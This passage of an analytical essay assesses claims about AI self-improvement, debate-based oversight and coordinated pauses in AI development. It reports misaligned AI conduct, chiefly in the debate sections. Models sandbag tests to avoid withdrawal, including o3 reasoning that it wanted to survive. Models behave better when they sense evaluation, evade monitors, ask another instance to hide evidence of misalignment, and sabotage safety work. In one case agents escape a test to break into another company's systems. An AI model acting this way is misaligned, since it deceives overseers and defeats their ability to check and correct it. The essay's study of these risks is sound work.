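In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement is also weaker if AI isn't the only cause of the extra speed. If a fifth of it came from elsewhere, as METR guesses, the same arithmetic gives a gain in labour of four to five times, before allowing for harder ideas.

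A tenfold gain would mean that every researcher did ten days' work in a day. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding in October that its agents, working unaided, still failed more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. Anthropic's internal models may be better, and people can help an agent that gets stuck. But it is at least as likely that the pace has less than doubled, or that AI is responsible for less of the speedup.

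Cotra claims that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, and Mowshowitz thinks that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. METR's figures can't establish that the acceleration compounds. A company that doubles its pace and stays there would produce the same scores that year as one whose pace will double again. And if ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra argues, AI has to help more every year just to maintain the doubled pace.

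### Human approval

The share of work that Claude now leads is the figure most relevant to human approval. According to Chan and colleagues, AI "autonomously completed" 1% of Anthropic's research and engineering in March 2026 and 26% in August, while people supervised only at a high level. Their source is a set of measurements Anthropic published in September, in which 26% of the work was at level 4 of Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic's starting figure was under 1%, and it was for February rather than March. "Autonomously completed" is too strong, because people still check the results and make the final decisions at level 4.

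Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extends the trend and expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027. Todd thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August figures has Claude leading half of the work in February 2027 and all of it about a year later. An S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of work led by Claude to other work keeps multiplying at the same rate, passes 90% in February 2027. Either trend could flatten if the remaining work needs the research judgement that agents lacked in the tests described earlier.

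Approval probably takes up little of a cycle. Suppose a new model takes six months, and people spend two weeks of that deciding whether to start the training run and whether the result is good enough to use. Skipping approval would shorten the cycle by about 8%. The time goes to work that people still have to do, such as choosing experiments and working out why one failed. Madden and McDermott don't distinguish approval from this work when they say that human approval keeps the cycle slow.

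Approval for public release slows the cycle even less. A company can use a model for research as soon as its own staff have access, and METR used the date of internal access to place unreleased models on its timeline. A long safety review before launch would protect customers, but the model could already be helping to build its successor during the review.

So the need for human work still slows the cycle, while the need for human approval hardly does. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". If AI learns to do that work, approval will be the only step that still needs people, and a company under pressure from competitors could reduce it to a formality. Madden and McDermott are right that people still approve each round, but this does not guarantee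 that the rounds will stay slow.

### Training time

Long training is a harder obstacle to remove, because it depends on chips and arithmetic. The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Suppose a cycle consists of nine months of research followed by a three-month run. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle falls from 12 months to just under four. However good the AI becomes, the cycle can't be shorter than three months unless the run gets shorter.

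This is a problem for the more dramatic forecasts. In the calculation where progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months, the software doubles in 4.5 months at first, then in 3.4, then in 2.6, and the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. From the third doubling onwards, each one is too short to fit a three-month run. The formula leaves out this delay because it assumes that every improvement goes back into research immediately. Some improvements can be used immediately, such as a way to run the existing model more cheaply, but others can't be used until a new model has been trained.

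Developers can shorten the wait. They can train a finished model further, which takes less time than the main run, or improve the software around an agent, which needs no training. More efficient methods also let them reach a given level of ability with a shorter run, though they may prefer to use the gain to build a stronger model. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much any of this can help.

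Anthropic's recent models suggest that "years" is already out of date. The company reported results on the same speed test for new models in May and November 2025 and in February and April 2026, at intervals of six, three and two months. These intervals show how often a better model becomes available to help with research. They don't show how long a training run takes, because some of the models may be earlier ones trained further, and a company can have several in preparation at once.

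Cycles of a few months could also bring more change than "slow" suggests. If research ran at ten times today's pace, a single three-month training run would allow time for about two and a half years' worth of progress at today's rate, all of which could go into the next model. Training time will probably keep new models months apart for the next few years, which would give people a regular point to stop and check, but it doesn't limit how much more capable each model could be than the last.

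## Whether AI systems can be trusted to check one another

People can use the months between models to examine the newest one, but they will learn little if it hides what it can do. Madden and McDermott give one example of such deception, from 2025, and suggest having AI systems debate one another while a person watches as a remedy. The example casts doubt on this remedy, because a model that deceives its overseers might also do so in a debate.

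### A test that a model failed on purpose

According to the version of the article Stuff published, OpenAI told a model that if it scored over 50% on a set of questions, it would count as too powerful and would no longer be used for that task. The model then got four out of ten right, although it reliably did better outside this test.

The example comes from work published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The testers told OpenAI's o3 model that they were measuring its abilities and asked it to do its best. During the test, o3 came across a note, marked for developers only, which said that the company wouldn't release models that did extremely well at chemistry. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, o3 wrote that it wanted to survive and so needed to "fail purposely". It settled on four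 right answers and six wrong ones. Researchers call this kind of deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

Madden and McDermott get the score right but soften the threat, since the note was about not releasing the model at all. They also don't say how often this happened, and their wording suggests that the model always responded this way. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) reports that the released version of o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of samples on a test called Sandbagging QA, which is almost certainly the one in the article.

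One time in nine is still a lot for a model that nobody had asked to fail. Some other tests in the study pushed the model hard towards a goal, but this one gave it none. Sandbagging is also hard to spot from a score, because a model that knew only four of the ten answers would get four out of ten as well. The researchers could tell that o3 was sandbagging because it wrote down its plan.

Near the end of the training stage that made o3 more capable, it misbehaved in 1.7% of samples on this test. The rate rose to 10.8% by its release, over a period that included its safety training. OpenAI describes such rises as rare. On a test where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period. OpenAI can't yet say whether o3 had become more honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being watched.

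### Training a model not to deceive

OpenAI and Apollo also tried to remove the deception through training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The researchers wrote a short list of principles that forbade covert actions and required the model to report any violations and refuse tasks it couldn't do honestly. They then trained versions of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to read and reason about these principles before acting.

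Other researchers had separately built the tests, which covered 26 kinds of situation in more than 180 environments. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, a roughly thirtyfold reduction in both cases. (The 13% is an average over many tests, so it isn't comparable with the 10.8% for Sandbagging QA.)

The training worked less well on conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, where a typical deception is falsely claiming to have finished a task. The rate in those conversations fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two results differently and says it doesn't fully understand the gap between them.

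One possible explanation is that the trained models had become better at noticing tests. To check whether this mattered, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. Removing remarks about being evaluated made the models deceive more, and inserting such remarks made them deceive less. So some of the thirtyfold improvement may come from models behaving well when they think somebody is checking. This is useful, but it wouldn't help when a model correctly concludes that nobody is checking.

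### From staged tests to ordinary use

A staged test can show that a model is able to deceive and that its training hasn't prevented it, but not how often it deceives in ordinary use. Testers choose situations in which deception would benefit the model, such as one where it finds a note saying it will be withdrawn if it answers well. Few users create such situations. A model may also behave better when it detects signs of a test, so the rate of deception in tests could be higher or lower than in ordinary use.

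OpenAI has a little evidence from real use. Its reviewers looked for what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled Codex conversations inside the company and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. o3's reasoning about the chemistry test would presumably have counted, though metagaming isn't deception and most deception may not involve it. These figures suggest that such reasoning is rare in ordinary work, or at least that models rarely write it down.

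The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its findings on sandbagging in its Frontier AI Trends Report. According to the law firm CMS's *New Frontier AI Trends Report released*, the institute found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but found no evidence yet that they do so spontaneously. The o3 result falls between these two cases, because nobody told the model to sandbag but the testers had built a situation that gave it a reason to. Madden and McDermott can therefore fairly say that researchers have caught models deceiving them, though a reader might wrongly imagine that this happened with a model in everyday use.

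Newer models do better on the test. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in both versions of Sandbagging QA and was the first OpenAI model not to sandbag on any task in that group. But on another of Apollo's sandbagging tests, about half of the samples in which GPT-5.5 had a reason to underperform included a remark that this might be a test of its alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend).

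The September findings on GPT-6 Astra are more troubling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could sandbag without the monitors noticing. It had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. Astra was instructed to evade the monitors, so the result shows that it can, not that it is inclined to. The card also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But the method that caught o3 would probably catch fewer models like Astra.

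Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, makes self-improvement harder to measure. A company has to test a model to find out whether it could take over the company's research, and a model that sandbagged on those tests would look safer than it was.

METR raised a related worry in its June 2026 review of GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote that if future models misbehaved much less, it might become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment, because the models might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had also reported to METR a kind of incident that bears directly on the article's remedy, in which a model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

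### How AI debate works

Madden and McDermott describe the remedy in one sentence, as debate among several AIs that serves as "a kind of self-check". The idea goes back to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, and the basic version works like this:

1. Somebody asks a question that has two competing answers, such as whether a change to some code is safe.
2. Two equally capable models, often copies of the same one, each defend one answer.
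3. They argue for a few rounds, and each can attack what the other has written.
4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides who is right.
5. If the debate is part of training, the winner gets a reward and the loser doesn't, so both learn to make arguments that survive an attack.

The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who knows less than either debater could still reach the right answer, because the honest debater would expose the other's lies.

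Suppose an AI agent proposes a 900-line change to the program that saves copies of a model during training. One debater argues that the change is safe. The other objects that two machines saving at the same time could overwrite each other's files. The first replies that the program has a lock, which lets only one machine write at a time. The second points out that the program chooses the file name three lines before it reaches the lock, so both machines could choose the same name. The judge could not have reviewed all 900 lines, but can read those three or ask an engineer to run the program on two machines at once. If the change were safe, the second debater would have to make up a fault, and the first could point to the line that deals with it.

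Debate saves the judge work because the debaters choose what to look at. If every claim in an argument rests on ten others, and this continues for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom, and a judge working alone might have to check them all. In a debate, the opponent picks the weakest claim at each level, so the judge follows one path down and checks one claim at the end. Irving similarly describes debate as a fast way to evaluate a large computation without following every branch.

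*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the 2018 result as a proof that debate with optimal play can answer questions in PSPACE when the judge can do only a modest amount of computing. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and it is thought to include many problems that the judge couldn't solve alone. Optimal play is a strong assumption, because it requires that both debaters always find the best argument and that the judge never makes a mistake about the last step.

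### What happened when people and models judged debates

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Consultancy is close to how most people use a chatbot. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments have found that judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

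Many of debate's early successes came from experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. A debater could win by quoting the right passage, so debate may have helped mainly by getting hidden evidence to the judge. Code review is a different problem, because the judge can usually see everything but has trouble understanding it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested debate without hidden texts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. The 507 human judgements came from non-experts, about half of whom started with the wrong general idea of the topic.

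| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People judging a debate alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People's votes combined and weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| People questioning a single AI consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 judging a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 judging a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, judging a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

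The improvement for people is statistically significant, but 57.6% is a low score when random guessing would give 50%. The percentages imply that only about 90 people judged debates in this way, so chance could have moved the final figure by about ten points in either direction. People who rated their confidence after a debate at 75 or more out of 100 did better, and were right 74% of the time. A company could therefore act on the confident verdicts and check the others more closely, although most of the verdicts in this experiment would have needed that closer check.

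The second half of the paper's title is too sweeping. The AI judges in the table already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to help them than people. Carro and colleagues also ran versions in which they told the AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, about half the gain for people. Claude Sonnet 4 and two other commercial models barely changed. It is hard to know what these versions measure, because a model that sticks to an assigned belief may just be following instructions.

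*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is closer to the problem of AI building AI, because half of it is about code. The researchers had a strong model write a solution to a programming contest problem or a logic puzzle. Another copy of the strong model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They averaged how well each judge identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

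Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five model pairs they tried, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as its judge. In those three pairs, the judges approved 7 to 10 fewer of every 100 wrong answers. This is the more important kind of mistake to prevent, because approving a wrong answer during training reinforces flawed work.

In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had written without checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks the critic's claims. This conclusion is tentative because the study covered only five pairs, but a company could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

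They also found that the back-and-forth added no measurable benefit. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit and was cheaper. Anthropic already has a separate copy of Claude review every proposed change to its code, so it may be getting most of the benefit of debate there. In the company's test on old code, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that had caused incidents, which suggests that one critique still misses many. The later rounds may be more useful in training, which Elasky and colleagues didn't study.

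Other researchers have begun to use debate in training, again with mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models trained through debate exploited flaws in their scoring, known as reward hacking, less often than models trained on an AI's ratings. They also cite a study in which training with a weaker AI judge made models better at mathematics but taught them to exploit the judge.

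### Arguments too long to check

In the code change example, the honest debater could find the faulty line, but the main theoretical objection to debate is that sometimes nobody can find the flaw. A dishonest debater might present a thousand-step argument with one wrong step, without knowing which step it is. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake. If it challenges a step at random, it has a one in a thousand chance of picking the bad one. To the judge, this looks the same as a debate in which the long argument is correct and the opponent is objecting without grounds. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it contradicts the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

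In June 2025, Irving and others published a reply called prover–estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Suppose the estimator gives each of a thousand claims a 99.9% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the claims are true is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The estimator can therefore justify a low probability for the conclusion without locating the mistake. The prover may then pick any claim whose estimate it disputes, and the two repeat the process on that claim.

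This probably won't work if the conclusion depends on whether a step is 99.9% or 99.99% likely, because no model is likely to estimate probabilities that precisely. (With the higher figure, the whole argument would be about 90% likely to hold.) The reply shows that the problem needn't be fatal, but it is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, and practical tests are scarce. Irving thinks the experiments since the original proposal have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. The debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment were at most 600 words long, which leaves little room for a thousand-step argument, so their results provide little evidence about this problem either.

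Their experiment does give another reason to doubt the assumption about lies. In one part, groups of AI judges read a debate and then discussed it. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed, a copy that held the right answer against the other two gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that held the wrong answer gave it up 17.7% of the time. In groups of different models the pattern was reversed, and the difference between mixed and identical groups was clear when there were seven judges. The judges were discussing a debate rather than arguing as opponents, but the results suggest that several copies of one model are a poor check on each other.

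### A critic that keeps quiet

Debate also depends on the critic trying to find faults, so the kind of deception the article describes could undermine its remedy. A model that sandbags on a chemistry test knows an answer and doesn't give it. A critic that noticed a dangerous flaw in another model's code and didn't mention it would be doing much the same thing, and the judge would see only two capable models that agreed.

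During training, rewarding the critic for exposing the flaw is supposed to prevent this. Once the models are working inside a company, they may no longer receive rewards, and the check then relies on habits left from training. The incident METR mentioned, in which one instance asked another to hide evidence, is a small sign that such habits can fail. Making the critic argue against every change wouldn't solve the problem, because it could raise a trivial objection and let a serious flaw pass.

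A company could make such silence less likely by using a critic from a different developer, though models trained on similar data may miss the same problems. It could also plant bugs in some of the changes and see whether the critic reports them. This would catch a critic that was careless or always silent. But a critic that recognised the test could still report the planted bugs and keep quiet about others, just as some models deceive less when they think somebody is evaluating them.

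Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether Claude models would undermine safety work. Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6 and was much more likely to produce outputs that didn't match its reasoning. Opus 4.7 didn't seem to do either. The institute couldn't rule out that awareness of being evaluated had changed the models' behavior. On this evidence, trust in one version of a model as a critic wouldn't automatically extend to the next, which is a problem when new versions come out every few months.

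### McDermott's project

McDermott's own work on debate belongs to Rinn, a network of seven research centres that Research Ireland, the state's research funding agency, launched in June 2026. His project is presumably part of the artificial intelligence centre, though the article doesn't say so. That centre builds on two older ones, ADAPT and Insight, according to ADAPT Centre's *Rinn AI to Advance National Research and Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Research Ireland puts the AI centre's funding at about €121.8 million, and Science|Business' *Irish government announces €460M investment* reports that the seven centres will operate over the next eight years.

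The article's one sentence remains the fullest public description of the project. Research Ireland's *Rinn Network* lists the centre's two broad goals (basic research in data science and AI, and research on challenges facing society) but doesn't mention debate. The article leaves out the project's budget, its dates, the models it will use and whether the human overseer will judge each debate or only watch. The overseer's role matters a lot because Carro and colleagues' results favour people as judges. Someone who only monitors a debate judged by another AI would be relying on the weaker part of the evidence.

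### Whether debate could keep up

If human review is already slowing AI research down, a check that needs a human judge could slow it further. A 600-word debate takes about three minutes to read and judge. Judging one debate for each of the 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring flags in a week would take roughly 5,000 hours, or the work of about 125 full-time employees, which a large AI company could afford. Judging one for each of the billion or more decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August would have taken more than 300,000 people.

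So people could judge only a small selection, and the rest would have AI judges or no debate at all. A company could instead train its models on people's verdicts, hoping they would stay honest when nobody was judging. Or it could randomly select the debates that people judge, so that a model never knew which of its actions a person would look at. Both plans are sensible, but they work less well if models can tell when somebody is watching, which the newest models increasingly seem able to do.

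The growing gap in ability between overseer and model is harder to deal with than the number of debates. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study that compared debate with three other kinds of oversight. For a given gap, debate did best, but every method worked less often as the model got stronger. If each new model is much more capable than the last and people's abilities stay the same, the gap widens with every cycle of self-improvement.

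One response is a chain in which people oversee a model slightly more capable than themselves, that model oversees a stronger one, and so on. But each link can fail. If oversight works 90% of the time at each of three links, and the failures are independent, the whole chain works only about 73% of the time. If the models shared a flaw or had reasons to cover for each other, the failures wouldn't be independent, and this calculation would be a poor guide to the real risk.

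Debate is also better suited to disputes that a quick test can settle, as it often can for a line of code. A dispute about a new mix of training data may last until somebody trains the model. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic puzzles because a computer can check the answers, and they don't claim that their results carry over to subjects where it can't. Debate could therefore make many routine code changes safer while helping people much less to decide whether to train the next model.

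## Whether a pause could be made to hold

If people can't check AI models fast enough, they could slow the models' development instead. Madden and McDermott want governments to curtail some AI research, but they see a coordination problem: "Pausing only works if everyone pauses." Before making this point in the version Stuff published, they cite four calls for caution, which asked for quite different things.

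### Four calls for caution

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model, so the request was narrower than the "pause on large-scale AI development" that Madden and McDermott describe. The signatories also saw the coordination problem. They wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include all the key developers, with governments imposing one if the companies didn't act quickly. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, writes that tens of thousands of people signed but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

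Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests another explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares learning from those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If other leading developers agreed with him, they didn't want a pause even if everyone joined, and the letter's failure would be poor evidence about developers who do want one.

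Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that he hadn't signed the letter because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. He said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international agreement against a country that stayed outside it. Madden and McDermott present the airstrike remark as advice to "those who understood the risks", which could wrongly suggest that he was calling for vigilantes.

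The article's third example is Anthropic's June essay, and the fourth is an encyclical (a formal letter to the Church) by Pope Leo XIV. Madden and McDermott call the encyclical thoughtful and well informed and say it urges slower AI development, but they don't quote it. A request to slow down, if that is what the Pope made, differs from a request to stop because a company can slow down a little without waiting for others.

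### Anthropic's conditions

Madden and McDermott write that Anthropic's leaders called for "a globally coordinated pause mechanism", which is accurate as long as one notices the word "mechanism". Favaro and Clark don't call for a pause now. They want the world to have the option of one, and Anthropic sets these conditions for it:

1. Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions.
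2. Each of them can verify that the others have actually stopped.
3. The agreement specifies what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

The third condition is easy to overlook. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. The charter doesn't name anyone to decide when a rival qualifies, so OpenAI would have to judge that itself while the rival was ahead.

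Felstead describes a more complete scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Testers check each leading model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. They all resume work once somebody has dealt with the danger and the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

Checking that everyone has stopped would be hard. Favaro and Clark write that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", that their inputs are general-purpose, and that a developer would have an enormous incentive to cheat. Satellites can photograph a large data centre as easily as a silo, but the same chips can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next, and the building looks the same from outside. Favaro and Clark point to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet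 Union signed in 1987, as proof that countries can verify agreements about complex technologies. But they add that such arrangements took decades to build, and that there isn't that much time now.

How hard it is to make a pause hold also depends on what developers agree to stop. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed AI debate, describes two versions in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). A company could stop only its largest training runs, or also stop small-scale research into making models more capable. Large runs need many chips for months, so they should be much easier to detect than small experiments. But if small-scale research continued, developers would keep discovering better methods, and the first large run after the pause could make up much of the lost time.

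"Only works if everyone pauses" is too strong. Anthropic's conditions don't require everyone to pause, since a company two years behind the frontier could carry on without undermining a six-month pause. Even a pause that left out China might achieve something, though it would have to be short. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If all the American companies stopped and the Chinese ones kept their pace, the Americans could pause for up to that long before falling behind.

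### Two developers deciding whether to pause

A simple game-theory model shows when verification would be enough. Two developers each decide whether to pause or keep racing. The numbers below represent how good each developer considers each outcome, and only their relative sizes matter.

| What happens | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| The developer pauses alone | 0 | 0 |
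| The developer races alone | 3 | 5 |

Let p be the probability that the other developer pauses. In the first version, pausing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is better when 4p is more than 2 + p, that is, when p is above 2/3. Both developers want to pause together, and only doubt about each other stops them. If each could see that the other had stopped, neither would have a reason to cheat, because pausing would be worth 4 and racing only 3.

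In the second version, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. This is more than the 4p from pausing for any probability, so a developer should race whatever it expects the other to do. Verification alone wouldn't change this, because a developer that confirmed its rival had stopped would still get 5 from racing and 4 from pausing. The developers also need enforcement, such as a fine of more than 1 for cheating. Yudkowsky's airstrike is an extreme example. If a developer expects only a half chance of being caught, the fine has to be twice as large.

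Parts of Favaro and Clark's essay fit each version. They say "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others verifiably did, as a developer in the first version would. They also say "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever carries on could inherit the lead, and this fits the second version. Their warning that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up fits both versions and explains the 0 for pausing alone.

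They may mean that Anthropic is in the first version and some of its rivals are in the second. This would be consistent, but a pause wouldn't hold. The rival would race whatever Anthropic did, Anthropic would expect this and race too, and both would get 2 when they could have had 4. Which version a developer is in probably depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Racing alone isn't worth much to a developer that expects the winner to lose control of its AI, but even a few months of it could be worth a great deal to one that expects AI to speed up its own research safely.

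The second version is less hopeless if the developers can respond to each other. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year, and that if one developer cheats, the other starts racing again as soon as it finds out. A developer caught after a month gets one month at a yearly rate of 5 and eleven months at a rate of 2, for a total of 2.25, far less than the 4 it would get by keeping the agreement. Cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than eight months. Quick detection could therefore go a long way towards enforcing the agreement, unless a month's head start was enough to win the race for good.

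A pause is harder to achieve with more developers. If there are five, and any one could spoil the pause, each needs all four of the others to join. Even if each of the four is 90% likely to join and they decide independently, the chance that all four do is about 66%, slightly below the two-thirds needed in the first version.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the chance that China would pause is close to zero. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If he is right, racing is the better choice in both versions. But he may be right only because China's leaders expect the United States not to pause either, in which case verification could change both countries' minds.

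### Stopping alone

Favaro and Clark write that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which lab was ahead. By November 2026, people were publicly debating this question under the name "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in AI safety, wrote against it. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as preferring a pause that everyone joins, including governments. His second choice is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. If both fail, he wants to keep the option of having the careful companies build a lead and use it to make their AI safe.

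Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to this last option in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). He argues that in practice it amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalistic case for racing. In both, people decide they are the good side and should therefore build the dangerous technology first.

Roger Dearnaley put numbers on the case for carrying on in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In his example, things have an 80% chance of going well if your company builds powerful AI quickly, 60% if a rival does, and 95% if there is a worldwide pause. Stopping alone is then the better bet only if it has more than a 57% chance of bringing about that pause. If the rival's figure were 75%, the threshold would fall to 25%. The argument depends heavily on how much safer a company is than its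 rivals, and as Felstead points out, every lab might believe that it is the careful one.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds that safety takes money and time, which only a company with a lead can spare. He thinks that if the leaders stopped, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he has less reason than most to accept the downsides of stopping.

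Irving replies that a company could stop for a limited time and start again if nobody followed. Its researchers would work on safety or products in the meantime, so it needn't fire them. In the first version of the table, if the payoffs build up evenly over ten months, pausing alone for one month lowers the company's payoff by 0.2. If the other developer then joins, each of the remaining nine months is worth 0.4 instead of 0.2, a total gain of 1.8. A trial pause is therefore worthwhile if the chance of being followed is above one in nine, compared with two in three for a pause that the company can't call off. This assumes that losing a month doesn't lose the race. Irving also concedes that a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

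Others think such calculations miss the point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, writes that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do. But stopping might not delay anything if a more reckless company then took the lead, so even this principle depends partly on what competitors would do.

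### The case against any pause

Amodei wants AI to slow down but opposes a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are very large, and he believes that developers can build it safely. A delay would harm patients if AI would otherwise cure diseases sooner, and Amodei's father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

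wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, worries that a pause would never end. On this view AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment, a pause would frighten investors away, and restarting would be very difficult. The author thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. A little evidence points the other way. On the day Anthropic announced a delay to its next model, ABC News reports, its shares rose 15.9%. A delay of weeks at one company is a long way from a worldwide pause, and share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't panic.

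### The call to slow down, the lawsuit and the bill

In the months after the Galway article, AI company employees began asking for help with coordination. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Clark, published a joint request to the US government titled *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the programmer and blogger Willison. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance because no company could credibly slow down alone.

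In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Amodei said this "does not mean halting model training", so he was asking for less than the pause his company had discussed in June. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman and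 Elon Musk responded favourably, but questions whether the industry should be regulating itself at all.

Within a week, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

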